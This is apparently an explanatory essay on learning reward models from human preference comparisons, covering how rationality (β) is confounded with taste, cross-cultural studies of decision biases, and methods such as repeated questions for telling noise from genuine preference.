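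Hess and Rose demonstrated the problem with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, who picked between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. In the simplest model, where everyone had the same tastes and scale, an hour of travel time was worth about 38 kroner. When they let scale vary but kept relative tastes the same, the model fitted far better and the value of an hour fell to less than 9 kroner. Anyone who took the better fit as proof that people differed only in scale would have cut the estimated value of travel time by more than three quarters.

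Hess and Rose then let tastes vary too, and compared two models with five parameters each. One had no separate scale and allowed people who cared more about time to also care more about money. The other treated the two tastes as unrelated and gave each person their own scale. The models fitted almost equally well, with log-likelihoods (a standard measure of fit) of −9,326.70 and −9,326.45. Hess and Rose attribute the difference to the random simulations they used to fit the models. The travellers' choices therefore could not show whether their tastes were linked or whether they differed in how consistently they chose.

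A researcher can still estimate taste and scale separately by assuming a shape for the distribution of each. Many users of the generalized model assume that tastes follow a bell curve and that scale follows a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of high values. Hess and Train point out that the estimated scale then includes whatever variation fits a lognormal curve better than a bell curve. The assumed curves therefore determine how variation is divided between scale and taste.

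Fiebig and colleagues conceded that their model could be seen as simply allowing more flexible distributions. Hess and Rose consider this the only correct interpretation, and their argument holds for any model of this kind. A developer who only wants to predict choices can still use whichever model fits best. In tests on ten datasets, Keane and Wasi (2013) found that simpler patterns of correlation were often adequate, but that the best pattern varied between datasets.

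The dispute also applies to models that compute β from demographics. Hess and Rose excluded models that tie scale to measured characteristics from their main criticism, but warned that these can also confound scale with taste. Hess and Train later objected to versions of the generalized model that tie scale to characteristics, because the estimated effect of a characteristic on scale also captures any differences in taste that go with it. This objection applies at least as strongly to Liu, Lu and Sun's coefficients for age and location, since their model has one reward for everybody.

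A low β can also result from factors the model leaves out, rather than from error. Hess and Train define scale by how much the factors included in a model affect a person's choices, relative to the factors left out. Someone who judges chatbot answers by a quality the reward model cannot represent, such as fidelity to a religious tradition, will get a low β however carefully they choose.

### Comparing men and women

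Sociologists have debated a similar problem in comparing groups. Tutz (2019), in *Modelling Heterogeneity*, traces the debate to Paul Allison's 1999 analysis of promotions from assistant to associate professor. Each published article appeared to improve men's log-odds of promotion about twice as much as women's. Discrimination could explain the difference, but articles could also have helped both equally while unmeasured influences on promotion varied twice as much among women, which would halve the measured effect of each article for them.

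Kuha and Mills replied in 2017 that the problem was largely illusory. Researchers who want to know how articles affect actual promotions can use the measured effect without assuming a hidden scale of merit behind it. This is a good reply for a study of promotions, but it doesn't help someone learning rewards, because a reward is the kind of hidden quantity that Kuha and Mills advise researchers not to worry about.

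Tutz shows that researchers cannot separate scale from effect with only one predictor, such as the number of articles. With several predictors they can, if they assume that at least one has the same underlying effect in both groups. Allison's method also needed this assumption. Tutz proposes choosing a predictor whose measured effects do not differ detectably between the groups.

With the lopsided Y, this would mean choosing the question about sources, where both groups have log-odds of 2. The groups would then have equal βs, and Y would care half as much as X about brevity. A researcher who instead assumed that the groups cared equally about brevity would give Y half of X's β and twice X's concern for sources, and would fit the choices equally well, since both versions fit perfectly. Tutz's rule also favours equal βs. If two groups care equally about something but differ in β, their measured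 log-odds will differ, so with enough data the rule will exclude the question that could have revealed the difference in β.

Tutz's examples make it hard to treat scale as a general measure of how carefully a group chooses. In a survey about whether sport is important in life, women's answers varied with age, marital status and family size about 0.6 times as strongly as men's did. In a German survey about confidence in the federal government, women's answers varied with income, age and interest in politics about 1.7 times as strongly as men's. Different people took the two surveys, but it would be odd if women were much less rational than men about sport and much more rational about government. Tutz suggests that scale may instead represent how distinct people's preferences are, and adds that we cannot tell from the formula which interpretation is right.

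A constant ratio between two groups' log-odds is still informative. If Y's log-odds were half of X's on a hundred unrelated questions, a single cause would be more likely than a hundred separate differences in taste. That cause could be more noise in Y's choices, or it could be that Y cares less about chatbot answers in general.

### When attention varies with the question

Lopsided log-odds proved that X and Y had different tastes only because each group had one β for both questions. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops that assumption. In Xing's model, β depends on how much attention people give to the difference between two particular answers. There is also a default term, η, for habits such as favouring a familiar format:

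log-odds = η + β(r(A) − r(B))

If η and β can take any values for each pair, every set of rewards fits the data. If η is always zero, every set of rewards that ranks the more often chosen answer higher in each pair still fits. The lopsided Y could therefore have exactly the same rewards as X, with a β of 1 when judging sources and 0.5 when judging length.

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. People may split evenly between two medical answers because both are good, or because one contains a dangerous error that few of them notice. A standard reward model will treat the answers as equally good in both cases.

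Uneven attention can lead a model to rank the wrong answer first even when most people judge each pair correctly. Suppose answer A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's faults are obvious beside B. If each pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

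Xing looked for traces of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. If a single score for each model explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of models (A against B, B against C, C against A) would sum to zero, apart from random variation. Nonzero sums accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The effect is small, and Xing acknowledges that combining votes from different people and prompts could produce it without any lapse of attention.

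A different dataset gives better evidence that β varies between people. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Everyone had the same goal, and the true gap was known because the experimenters set the angles. The participants' βs still varied sixfold, from 0.45 to 2.70. If people differ this much on a simple visual task, developers have little reason to assume they are equally consistent when comparing long answers.

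### Comparing three answers instead of two

Anonymous data add another difficulty, because the developer does not know which annotators share a set of values. Chidambaram and colleagues address this in a 2025 paper on direct preference optimization, subtitled *The necessity of ternary preferences*. According to the summary in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), comparisons of two answers can mix the preferences of different subpopulations so that nobody can separate them without richer feedback or further assumptions.

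For example, suppose half the people in one population rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Both populations split evenly on every pair, so anonymous comparisons of two answers look identical. But everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second, so a developer looking for a compromise would need to know which population they had. They could tell if each person ranked all three answers.

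An even split could also come from people who have no preference and click at random because they have to choose something. To address this problem, *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proposes asking people the same question again and letting them abstain.

Rankings do not solve the scale problem. If a person picks the best of three answers by the Boltzmann formula, and then the better of the remaining two, the probability of each ranking still depends only on β multiplied by the rewards. The developer would learn which combinations of preferences exist, but not whether a group whose rankings show only weak preferences is careless or indifferent.

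### What each model identifies

The table lists what unlimited comparisons would determine under each of the four models, if the annotators are known and each has one β for all questions.

| Model | What comparisons determine | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, shared β | Ratios between reward gaps | One unit and one sign for everybody |
| Shared reward, separate βs | Ratios between reward gaps, and between people's βs | One unit and one sign for everybody |
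| Separate rewards, shared β | Ratios between reward gaps, within and between people | One unit and one sign for everybody |
| Separate rewards, separate βs | Ratios between one person's own reward gaps | A unit and a sign for each person |

If everyone has the same reward and the same β, leaving the reward's unit undetermined does no harm, and developers settle the reward's sign by assuming that β is positive. Comparisons can also show that this model is wrong, because it predicts the same log-odds for everyone on any given question.

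If people share a reward but have separate βs, their log-odds can differ but must stay proportional. Hosseini and colleagues prove that comparisons then determine all the rewards and βs, apart from a common scale and sign and a constant added to every reward. Their proof requires a chain of comparisons linking all the options, and a chain of annotators in which neighbours have judged at least one pair in common. In their control tasks, no two annotators judged the same pair. The shared neural network still let one annotator's answers influence the estimates for another, but they acknowledge that the proof does not cover this case. Comparisons can also refute this model, as the lopsided Y does.

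A developer who uses separate rewards and a shared β can compare how much different people care, but only because the model assumes that everyone is equally consistent. Answers to separate questions cannot refute that assumption, because the rewards can be adjusted to fit any log-odds.

If each person has a separate reward and a separate β, the developer can learn how strong each of a person's preferences is relative to their others, but not whether the whole set is reversed. The comparisons also don't show how one person's unit of reward relates to another's. A model with separate rewards and a shared β fits exactly the same data, so a better fit cannot show that people's βs differ when their rewards can differ too.

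Adding a systematic bias for each person creates a further ambiguity because choices depend only on the sum of the reward and the bias, as with Beliaev and Pedarsani's deviations. To determine any of the quantities that choices leave undetermined, a developer needs an assumption or another kind of data, such as the two anchors in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026).

### Whether more people would help

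Recruiting more annotators doesn't resolve the ambiguity if each has their own reward. Suppose every annotator answers the same hundred unrelated questions many times, which gives the developer a hundred log-odds per person. If everybody shares one reward, each new person adds only one unknown, their β. If everybody has their own reward, each new person adds 101 unknowns, a hundred reward gaps and a β, so the gap between unknowns and log-odds grows by one with every recruit.

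*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) shows how much observing additional people can help when they all share the same reward. Its example is a racing team that can watch professional drivers, test drivers and trainees. The analysis assumes that one expert is optimal and that the observer knows an upper bound on how suboptimal each of the others is. It then examines which rewards are compatible with everyone's behaviour.

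Suppose the best driver takes the inside line through a corner and a trainee takes the outside line. The best driver's choice shows that the inside line is worth at least as much as the outside one. If the observer also knows that the trainee loses at most 0.1 units by taking the outside line, then the inside line is worth at most 0.1 units more. Observing the best driver alone would not give this upper bound.

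Observing the trainee reveals nothing more about the reward if they drive exactly like the best driver, or if the limit on how much worse they do is so loose that any reward satisfies it. The most informative people act differently from the best expert but do almost as well. Poiani and colleagues also find that estimating the whole set of compatible rewards takes more data when there are more experts to observe.

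The limit of 0.1 is itself information about the size of a reward gap, which choices alone do not provide. The method also depends on the drivers wanting the same thing. If a developer applied it to two diners, one who always orders steak and one who always orders lentils, and assumed that the second had the same tastes but chose slightly less skillfully, the developer would conclude that the first would hardly mind lentils. If the second diner were actually a vegetarian, that conclusion would have no basis, and neither diner's orders would reveal the mistake.

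## Whether biases in reasoning and choice differ between cultures

A developer who wants to give groups separate bias parameters needs some reason, beyond the groups' choices, to think their biases differ. Psychologists and economists have looked for such differences by giving the same tasks to people in many countries. They have found sizeable differences in patience and in how noisy people's choices are, and smaller differences in most other biases. They still disagree about cultural differences in perception and reasoning. A difference in results is evidence of different biases only if neither values nor circumstances explain it.

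### Three readings of a group difference

Suppose most people in one country take $100 now over $110 in a year, while most people in another country wait. The people who take the $100 may have different values, such as caring more about helping a relative this month than about having slightly more next year. They may also have different beliefs or live in different circumstances. If they think the later payment has less than a 91% chance of arriving, taking the $100 maximises the money they can expect, because 91% of $110 is about $100. Or they may be making an error, such as giving in to a temptation they will regret.

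If the group has different values, a financial assistant trained on these choices should help them get the money sooner. If they doubt that the payment will come, it should check whether the doubt is justified, and recommend waiting when somebody guarantees the money. It should correct for a bias only if they are making an error.

Doubt can even produce the same choices as the hyperbolic discounting that led Emil to take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but to wait the extra day when both payments were a month away. Suppose he thinks any promised future payment has a 15% chance of never arriving, however long the wait. Tomorrow's $110 is then worth $93.50 on average, which is less than $100 today. When both payments are a month away, he doubts them equally, so they are worth $85 and $93.50, and he prefers to wait for the larger one. People with good reason to distrust promises can therefore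 look biased towards the present without making any mistake.

### Patience with money in 61 countries

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between hypothetical sums of money. The first choice was between about a tenth of a typical monthly household income now and 10% more in a year, which for Americans meant $500 or $550. Anyone who took the $500 was then offered $600 in a year and, if they still refused to wait, $750. Anyone who chose to wait was offered later payments of $510 and $505 instead. The researchers repeated the questions with money that participants owed, and again with sums ten times as large.

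Further questions tested for five anomalies, patterns of choice that standard discounting does not predict. One was present bias, the kind of switch Emil made. Another was gain–loss asymmetry, in which people discount money they will receive more heavily than money they will pay. The researchers also combined each person's answers into a score from 0 (most patient) to 19 (least patient).

The average score was 10.3. Japan had the lowest national average, at 7.1, and Argentina the highest, at 14.1. If scores in both countries follow bell curves with the spreads that Ruggeri and colleagues report, a randomly chosen Argentine would be less patient than a randomly chosen Japanese participant about 92% of the time.

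But those are the two most extreme of the 61 countries. Across the whole sample, differences between countries explained no more than 20% of the variation in scores, so knowing someone's country would reduce the typical error in guessing their score by at most about 11%. Country explained even less of the variation in anomalies, between 2% and 8%. All the anomalies appeared in every country, and 54% of participants showed at least one.

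Economic conditions could explain much of the gap between countries. Ruggeri and colleagues found that people discounted the future more in countries with lower incomes, greater inequality and higher inflation, especially where inflation was extreme. If prices rise by 50% in a year, $750 a year from now will buy only what $500 buys today, so even a perfectly patient person could reject every delayed offer in the survey. Argentina has a long history of high inflation, so its score is weak evidence that Argentines are unusually short-sighted. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that preferring money sooner is rational and typical in a bad financial environment.

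Inflation is probably only part of the explanation. It also makes paying debts later more attractive, but in countries with severe hyperinflation people showed extreme discounting only for money they would receive. They may have doubted that promised money would arrive but still expected creditors to collect. They may also have disliked being in debt, which would be a difference in values. The survey does not distinguish between these explanations.

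The results for present bias show why impatience is not enough to infer a bias. Present bias was slightly more common in richer countries and less common where inflation was high. This doesn't prove that people in poorer countries have a weaker bias, because the questions detect it through switching, and somebody who always takes the earlier payment never switches. But a developer who gave these people a stronger present bias because they chose early payments would be using the wrong evidence. If inflation causes those choices, the developer should include inflation in the model, so that its effect also applies to a Japanese person who moved to Argentina.

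National differences in patience about money seem fairly stable across surveys. *Universal time preference* combines many studies into a single patience score for each country. Across 76 countries, this score correlates at 0.89 with patience in the Global Preferences Survey, although the agreement may be partly automatic if that survey was one of the studies combined. Stable differences in people's answers could come from a lasting bias, but also from lasting values or distrust of banks.

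### Marshmallows and gifts

Patience about money is also not the same as patience in general. Yanaoka, Michaelson and Guild (2022), in *Cultures Crossing*, and their co-authors gave a version of the marshmallow test to 80 children in Japan and 58 in the United States, all aged four or five. A child could have one treat immediately or two if they waited for the experimenter to come back, which took up to 15 minutes. The researchers randomly chose whether the treat was a marshmallow or a small wrapped gift. These were the median waits:

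| Children | Marshmallow | Wrapped gift |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 15.0 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| United States | 3.7 minutes | 14.5 minutes |

If a developer fitted one patience parameter for each country, Japanese children would appear more patient in the marshmallow data, and American children would appear more patient in the gift data. Yuko Munakata, one of the researchers, told the University of Colorado Boulder (2022) that Japanese children would have seemed to have better self-control if the study had used only sweets.

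Yanaoka and colleagues had predicted the reversal from local customs. Japanese children usually wait to eat until everyone has food, at home and at school. American children often wait to open presents, which may sit under a tree for days before Christmas, while Japanese children tend to open theirs straight away.

The researchers also asked parents how often their children waited for others before eating. Japanese children had the stronger habit, and those with stronger habits tended to wait longer for the marshmallow (a correlation of 0.57). The habit did not significantly predict how long they waited for the gift. A general difference in self-control would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

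A difference in tastes does not explain the marshmallow result either, because American and Japanese children said they liked marshmallows about equally. It might explain some of the gift result, since American children liked opening gifts more. The researchers did not measure habits of waiting to open gifts, so the evidence for habit is weaker for gifts than for marshmallows. The samples were also small, and the families came only from around Boulder, Colorado, and around Kyoto and Osaka.

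Habits do not fit neatly into any of the three readings. A Japanese child may wait because they value good manners, because experience has taught them that everyone soon gets to eat, or because waiting at a table has become automatic. Automatic waiting could lead to an error in some situations, but here it earned the child a second marshmallow. Neither group had a single level of patience, so a developer who estimates each group's patience from one kind of reward may get the direction of the difference between groups wrong for another kind.

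### Risky choices

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, describes several systematic departures from the standard economic account of risky choice. One is the certainty effect. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair only divides both chances by four, so someone who multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability would make the same choice both times, however much they valued the extra $1,000.

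The original prospect theory experiments, published in 1979, used small groups of students and staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, in 13 languages. By their count, the results replicated for 16 of the 17 questions, and for 12 of the 13 between-question comparisons that reveal the biases. Most effects were smaller than in the original experiments.

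Ten of the 13 comparisons replicated in every country. The other three tested the reflection effect, a reversal in people's attitude to risk when gains become losses, and one of them replicated in only 16% of countries. Replication rates ranged from 15% to 100% across individual questions, but only from 69% to 94% across countries. A developer modeling these biases would therefore gain more from choosing the right biases than from choosing separate ones for each country.

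This conclusion applies to a fairly narrow range of people. Fourteen of the 19 places were in Europe, none was in Africa, and two thirds of the participants had been to university.

L'Haridon and Vieider (2019), in *All over the map*, covered more of the world and used real money. They tested 2,939 students in 30 countries across every inhabited continent, with expected winnings of about €18 per student, adjusted for local prices. The students considered 28 gambles and, for most of the gambles, chose between the gamble and each of a series of sure amounts. For example, if a student chose a gamble over €8 but chose €9 over the gamble, the gamble was worth about €8.50 to them.

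L'Haridon and Vieider estimated several quantities from these answers. Sensitivity to probability is how much a person responds when a moderate chance rises or falls. Pessimism about gains is how much they underweight the chance of winning. Loss aversion is how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. Noise is how widely the answers scattered around the model's predictions.

Students in every country studied were less sensitive to probability than the standard account requires and weighted losses more heavily than gains. In the pooled data, a loss counted about 1.9 times as much as an equal gain. The strength of these tendencies differed between countries, and the table compares the share of the variation that lay between countries with the shares for patience.

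| What the researchers measured | Share of variation between countries |
|---|---|
| Patience score (Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) | At most 20% |
| Anomalies in patience (Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) | 2% to 8% |
| Pessimism about gains (l'Haridon and Vieider) | 13.3% |
| Optimism about losses (l'Haridon and Vieider) | 6.4% |
| Sensitivity to probability (l'Haridon and Vieider) | Over 30% |
| Loss aversion and noise (l'Haridon and Vieider) | Similar to sensitivity |

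Even if differences between countries accounted for 30% of the variation, most of it would still be between people in the same country. A developer who knew only someone's country could reduce the typical error in a guess about them by about 16%. That would be useful for a new user, but once a person has made enough choices, those choices will usually be a better guide than their country, as in partial pooling.

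Patterns between countries can also mislead a developer about individuals. Students in poorer countries took more risks than students in richer ones, but within a country, richer people usually take more risks. A developer who applied the first pattern to a poor person in a rich country would expect that person to take more risks than average, when they are more likely to take fewer.

Income and a few other facts about each country accounted for roughly 40% to 70% of the differences between countries, which gives some support to the view that the differences reflect people's circumstances. L'Haridon and Vieider found almost no role for cultural attitudes such as individualism, and little for religion. But according to the article's supplement, they tested attitudes and religion while holding country constant, so they could detect whether more individualistic students differ from their compatriots,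 but not whether culture explains the differences between countries.

Not all of these departures are clearly errors. Someone may weight losses twice as heavily as gains because losing feels twice as bad to them. Insensitivity to probability is a better candidate for an error. It was weaker among students with better grades, which l'Haridon and Vieider take as consistent with a failure of rationality.

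### Which countries make noisier choices

L'Haridon and Vieider's noise estimates are probably the most direct evidence for giving populations separate βs. L'Haridon and Vieider allow each country its own attitudes to risk and treat the remaining scatter as noise, whereas Liu, Lu and Sun assume that everyone has the same preferences when they estimate coefficients for American and other annotators.

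The supplement reports noise as a fraction of the gap between a gamble's best and worst outcomes. The table converts it into euros for a gamble that pays either €20 or nothing. The last column gives the implied β relative to the United States, calculated on the basis that doubling the noise halves β. The figures are for men, and women's choices were slightly noisier.

| Country | Noise | Typical scatter on a €20 gamble | Implied β (United States = 1) |
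|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 0.134 | €2.70 | 1.16 |
| Japan | 0.152 | €3.00 | 1.03 |
| United States | 0.156 | €3.10 | 1 |
| China | 0.156 | €3.10 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 0.184 | €3.70 | 0.85 |
| India | 0.244 | €4.90 | 0.64 |
| Nicaragua | 0.323 | €6.50 | 0.48 |
| Nigeria | 0.347 | €6.90 | 0.45 |

When two answers have similar rewards, a developer who used these figures as βs would need about five comparisons from Nigerian students to get as much information as one from American students provides.

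However, some of the scatter may reflect differences in people's attitudes to risk rather than error. The figures in the table come from a model that assumes all the men in a country have the same attitudes to risk, so any disagreement between them counts as noise. L'Haridon and Vieider also fitted a model that let attitudes vary from person to person, and country still explained around 30% of the variation in noise, so differences in attitudes are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

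L'Haridon and Vieider list three sources of noise: slips in recording an answer, miscalculation, and a mismatch between their model and how people decide. If the model describes American students better than Nigerian ones, the Nigerians' choices will look noisier. The format of the task may matter too. Humanities students made noisier choices than economics students, by 0.018, or about two thirds of the gap between the United Kingdom and the United States. L'Haridon and Vieider suspect that students in the noisier subjects had less experience of formal mathematics or had chosen those subjects because they were weaker at it.

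Some populations were less reliable than others in a pencil-and-paper test about lotteries, and this is plausibly a difference in errors. But it doesn't show that the same people are less reliable when they judge whether a chatbot's advice is kind or its recipe works. Answers were also noisier in poorer countries and differed little in noise between the United States, China and Japan, so schooling or familiarity with such tests is a more likely cause than a difference between Western and Eastern ways of thinking.

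### Syllogisms and bears

Psychologists have also asked whether people in different cultures reason differently. In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed people in Central Asia, many of whom had never been to school. He told them that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He asked what colour bears were there. Many of those without schooling would not answer because they had never been there. People with even a little schooling usually answered that the bears were white.

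One unschooled villager explained that he would believe an old man who had seen a white bear and told others about it, but that he had never seen one himself and so could not say. He had a rule about when to make a claim and applied it correctly, so his answer does not show that the unschooled villagers could not reason from premises. He differed from Luria in what he believed a sensible person does with a stranger's statement about distant bears. Schoolchildren have learned that they must accept whatever the questioner says in this kind of question.

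If the interviews were scored as a logic test, these villagers would be assigned a low β or a systematic bias against deduction. A system that used this score would give less weight to their judgement on matters where their caution about hearsay was a strength. The interviews are good evidence that schooling changes how people answer such questions, but much weaker evidence that it changes whether they can draw an inference, since many of the villagers declined to reason from the premises they were given.

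### Intuitions about knowledge

In 2001, the philosophers Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that students from different cultural backgrounds disagreed about what counts as knowledge. In one of their stories, Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. He does not know that the Buick was stolen and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob has good reason for his belief, but it is true by luck. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, and most say that Bob does not know that Jill drives an American car.

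About three quarters of the Western students agreed. Most of the East Asian students, and most of those with family from the Indian subcontinent, said that Bob did know. But the last two groups had only 23 students each, and the result did not replicate. Edouard Machery, Stich and colleagues later gave Gettier cases to people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, and most people in all four countries denied that the character had knowledge.

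In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Joshua Knobe recalls that early studies, such as one from 2001, appeared to show radically different patterns of intuition between groups. His 2019 review, *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, concludes that later research mostly found the opposite, with effects observed in one demographic group repeatedly turning up in others.

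Stich and Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, call Knobe's account seriously mistaken and misleading about the research. According to Stephen Downes's summary of the exchange, they identified 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that found demographic differences. Knobe answered that many of these studies compared people with different personalities or thinking styles rather than different cultures, ages or genders. He also argues, in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, that the central pattern survives even in studies where the groups differ significantly.

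Both sides can be right, because they are partly counting different things. Suppose 80% of people in one country and 65% in another say that Bob does not know. With a large enough sample, this difference is statistically significant and belongs on Stich and Machery's list, but most people in both countries still give the same answer, as Knobe would expect. Such a difference would justify letting the strength of a tendency vary between groups in a bias model, but not giving each group a different kind of planner. The risky choices in 19 countries followed much the same pattern.

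It is also unclear whether someone who says that Bob knows has made an error. They may use the word "know" more broadly, or a translator may have chosen a word with a slightly different meaning. Philosophers disagree about how charitably to interpret such answers, and the survey percentages do not show who is right.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion

An optical illusion should be a better test of whether populations make different errors, because anyone with a ruler can find the right answer. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are the same length, but the one with fins that spread outwards at each end looks longer than the one with fins that fold back like arrowheads.

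In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues showed people in more than a dozen societies the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American students in Evanston, Illinois, saw a large difference in length, while people in many other societies saw a small one, and San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa seemed to see almost none. Segall and colleagues proposed that people learn the illusion by growing up among buildings with straight edges and square corners. In 2010, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan used this as a leading example in arguing that psychologists had generalised too readily from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

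Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this explanation is almost certainly false. Animals from a range of habitats see the illusion too. It works with curves, dots or faces in place of straight fins, and it also works by touch. In one experiment, blindfolded people felt two raised lines on braille paper and judged them equal only when one was about 1.3 times as long as the other, almost exactly the same ratio as for sight.

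The most striking evidence comes from nine children in northern India, aged 8 to 16, who had been blind from birth because of cataracts. Surgeons gave each of them a new lens in one eye. Researchers tested the children soon after removing the eyepatch, and all nine saw the illusion in every version. Henrich and colleagues have objected that the sample was tiny, the measure was crude and it was uncertain how well the children could see before surgery. Amir and Firestone reply that nine out of nine is enough to show that people don't need years among carpentered corners to see the illusion. They add that people blind all their lives also felt it by touch.

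These findings concern the illusion's origin. They do not prove that it is equally strong everywhere, since the test in India recorded only which line looked longer, not by how much. But Amir and Firestone also find the historical evidence for differences in strength inconsistent. In 1901, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported a weaker illusion among the Murray Islanders of the Torres Strait than among English adults. Four years later, he found that the Todas of India also saw a weaker illusion than the English, but that two forest-dwelling groups, the Urális and Sholagas, saw the strongest of all. Under the carpentry explanation, the forest-dwellers should have seen a weak illusion.

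Amir and Firestone do not claim that culture never affects vision, and researchers still dispute how much it does. If the strength of the illusion varies between populations, a separate parameter for each would be easy to justify in principle, because nobody prefers to misjudge the length of a line. The developer would still need to measure the illusion's strength again with modern methods, since studies more than 50 years old have conflicting results about which populations see it most strongly.

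## Evidence beyond choices that helps tell preferences from errors

Ordinary choices don't show whether a group with a low β is careless or wants something else, and most chatbot answers can't be checked against an independent measurement. To help tell these explanations apart, developers can ask a question twice, have everyone rate the same examples, or set a task with a known goal. All of these methods rely on assumptions that may hold for some groups but not others.

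### Asking the same question again

An annotator who picks answer A with probability P will give the same answer to a repeated question with probability P² + (1 − P)², provided they don't remember their first answer. This probability is 79% for the careful minority with different tastes and 53% for careless annotators with the same overall record. Unusual tastes lower an annotator's agreement with other people but not with themselves.

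Checking consistency by repeating questions penalises weak preferences. Ben, who picks the blunt answer 55% of the time, repeats his choice about half the time, which could mean that he is careless or that he has no preference. To find out which, a developer could repeat some questions on which nobody is likely to be indifferent, such as a choice between a sensible answer and gibberish. If Ben is consistent on those, his inconsistency elsewhere probably reflects indifference.

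Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's questions, with at least 20 other questions in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is harder in a short survey. PRISM participants supplied about 28 comparisons each, so 15 repeats would mean repeating more than half of each person's comparisons. Even with 20 repeats, the measured self-agreement rate for someone whose true rate is 80% will typically be off by about 9 percentage points.

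### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators have preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people's answers to the same political question, months apart, were close to random. Many people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types:

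| Type | What lies behind the response | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot, from whatever stands out | Improve the question and treat the response with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the answer, the scale or the task | Fix the task or screen annotators |
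| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though it may be unsettled | Train on it |

A low β gives the first three types less weight without distinguishing between them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a model with more parameters could fit the inconsistencies, but object that it would not show which responses to exclude and which questions to rewrite.

Researchers looked for people in PRISM who had scored the same model's answer to the same prompt more than once, and found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 as a reply to "Hello". Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences,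 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

This classification depends on the researchers' own view of what people could care about. They counted all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes because they could not think of a reason to prefer one reply over another. But PRISM participants often scored several answers together, so the same greeting might have scored 100 next to a worse reply and 50 next to a better one.

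It is also unclear how common such inconsistency is. In the main analysis, scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20%). Only 65 of those 136 pairs had both the same prompt and the same answer, so in the others the person may have had good reason to give different scores. The rate was 55% in a robustness check in the same paper, possibly because the check compares different answers to one prompt.

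### Rewording the question

A developer can also ask the same thing in different words. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the United States rate the harmfulness of 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of these requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate its boron levels.

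But the requests in a pair may not have been equivalent. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and sometimes kept two of them. The two reactor requests had average ratings of 80 and 65, which suggests that many people saw a real difference between them. The second pair, about finding weaknesses in software, gives better evidence of inconsistency, because the averages were 48 and 49 but 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart. In the third pair, about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, only 5% of people gave ratings that far apart.

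Two requests can be equivalent for one group and not for another. One of the software requests mentions "penetration testing" and the other a "security researcher". Somebody who knows that penetration testing is a legitimate job will see little difference, but somebody who has never heard of it may reasonably find the first request more alarming. A developer who treats that person's ratings as inconsistent is mistaking unfamiliarity with a term for carelessness.

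### What happens when developers filter inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator on PluriHarms. They used three language models to sort the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of their ratings drawn at random

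The ratio is near 0 when a person rates everything in a theme alike, and near 1 when their ratings vary as much within the theme as across all subjects. Most annotators scored below 1. The half with the lower ratios rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements.

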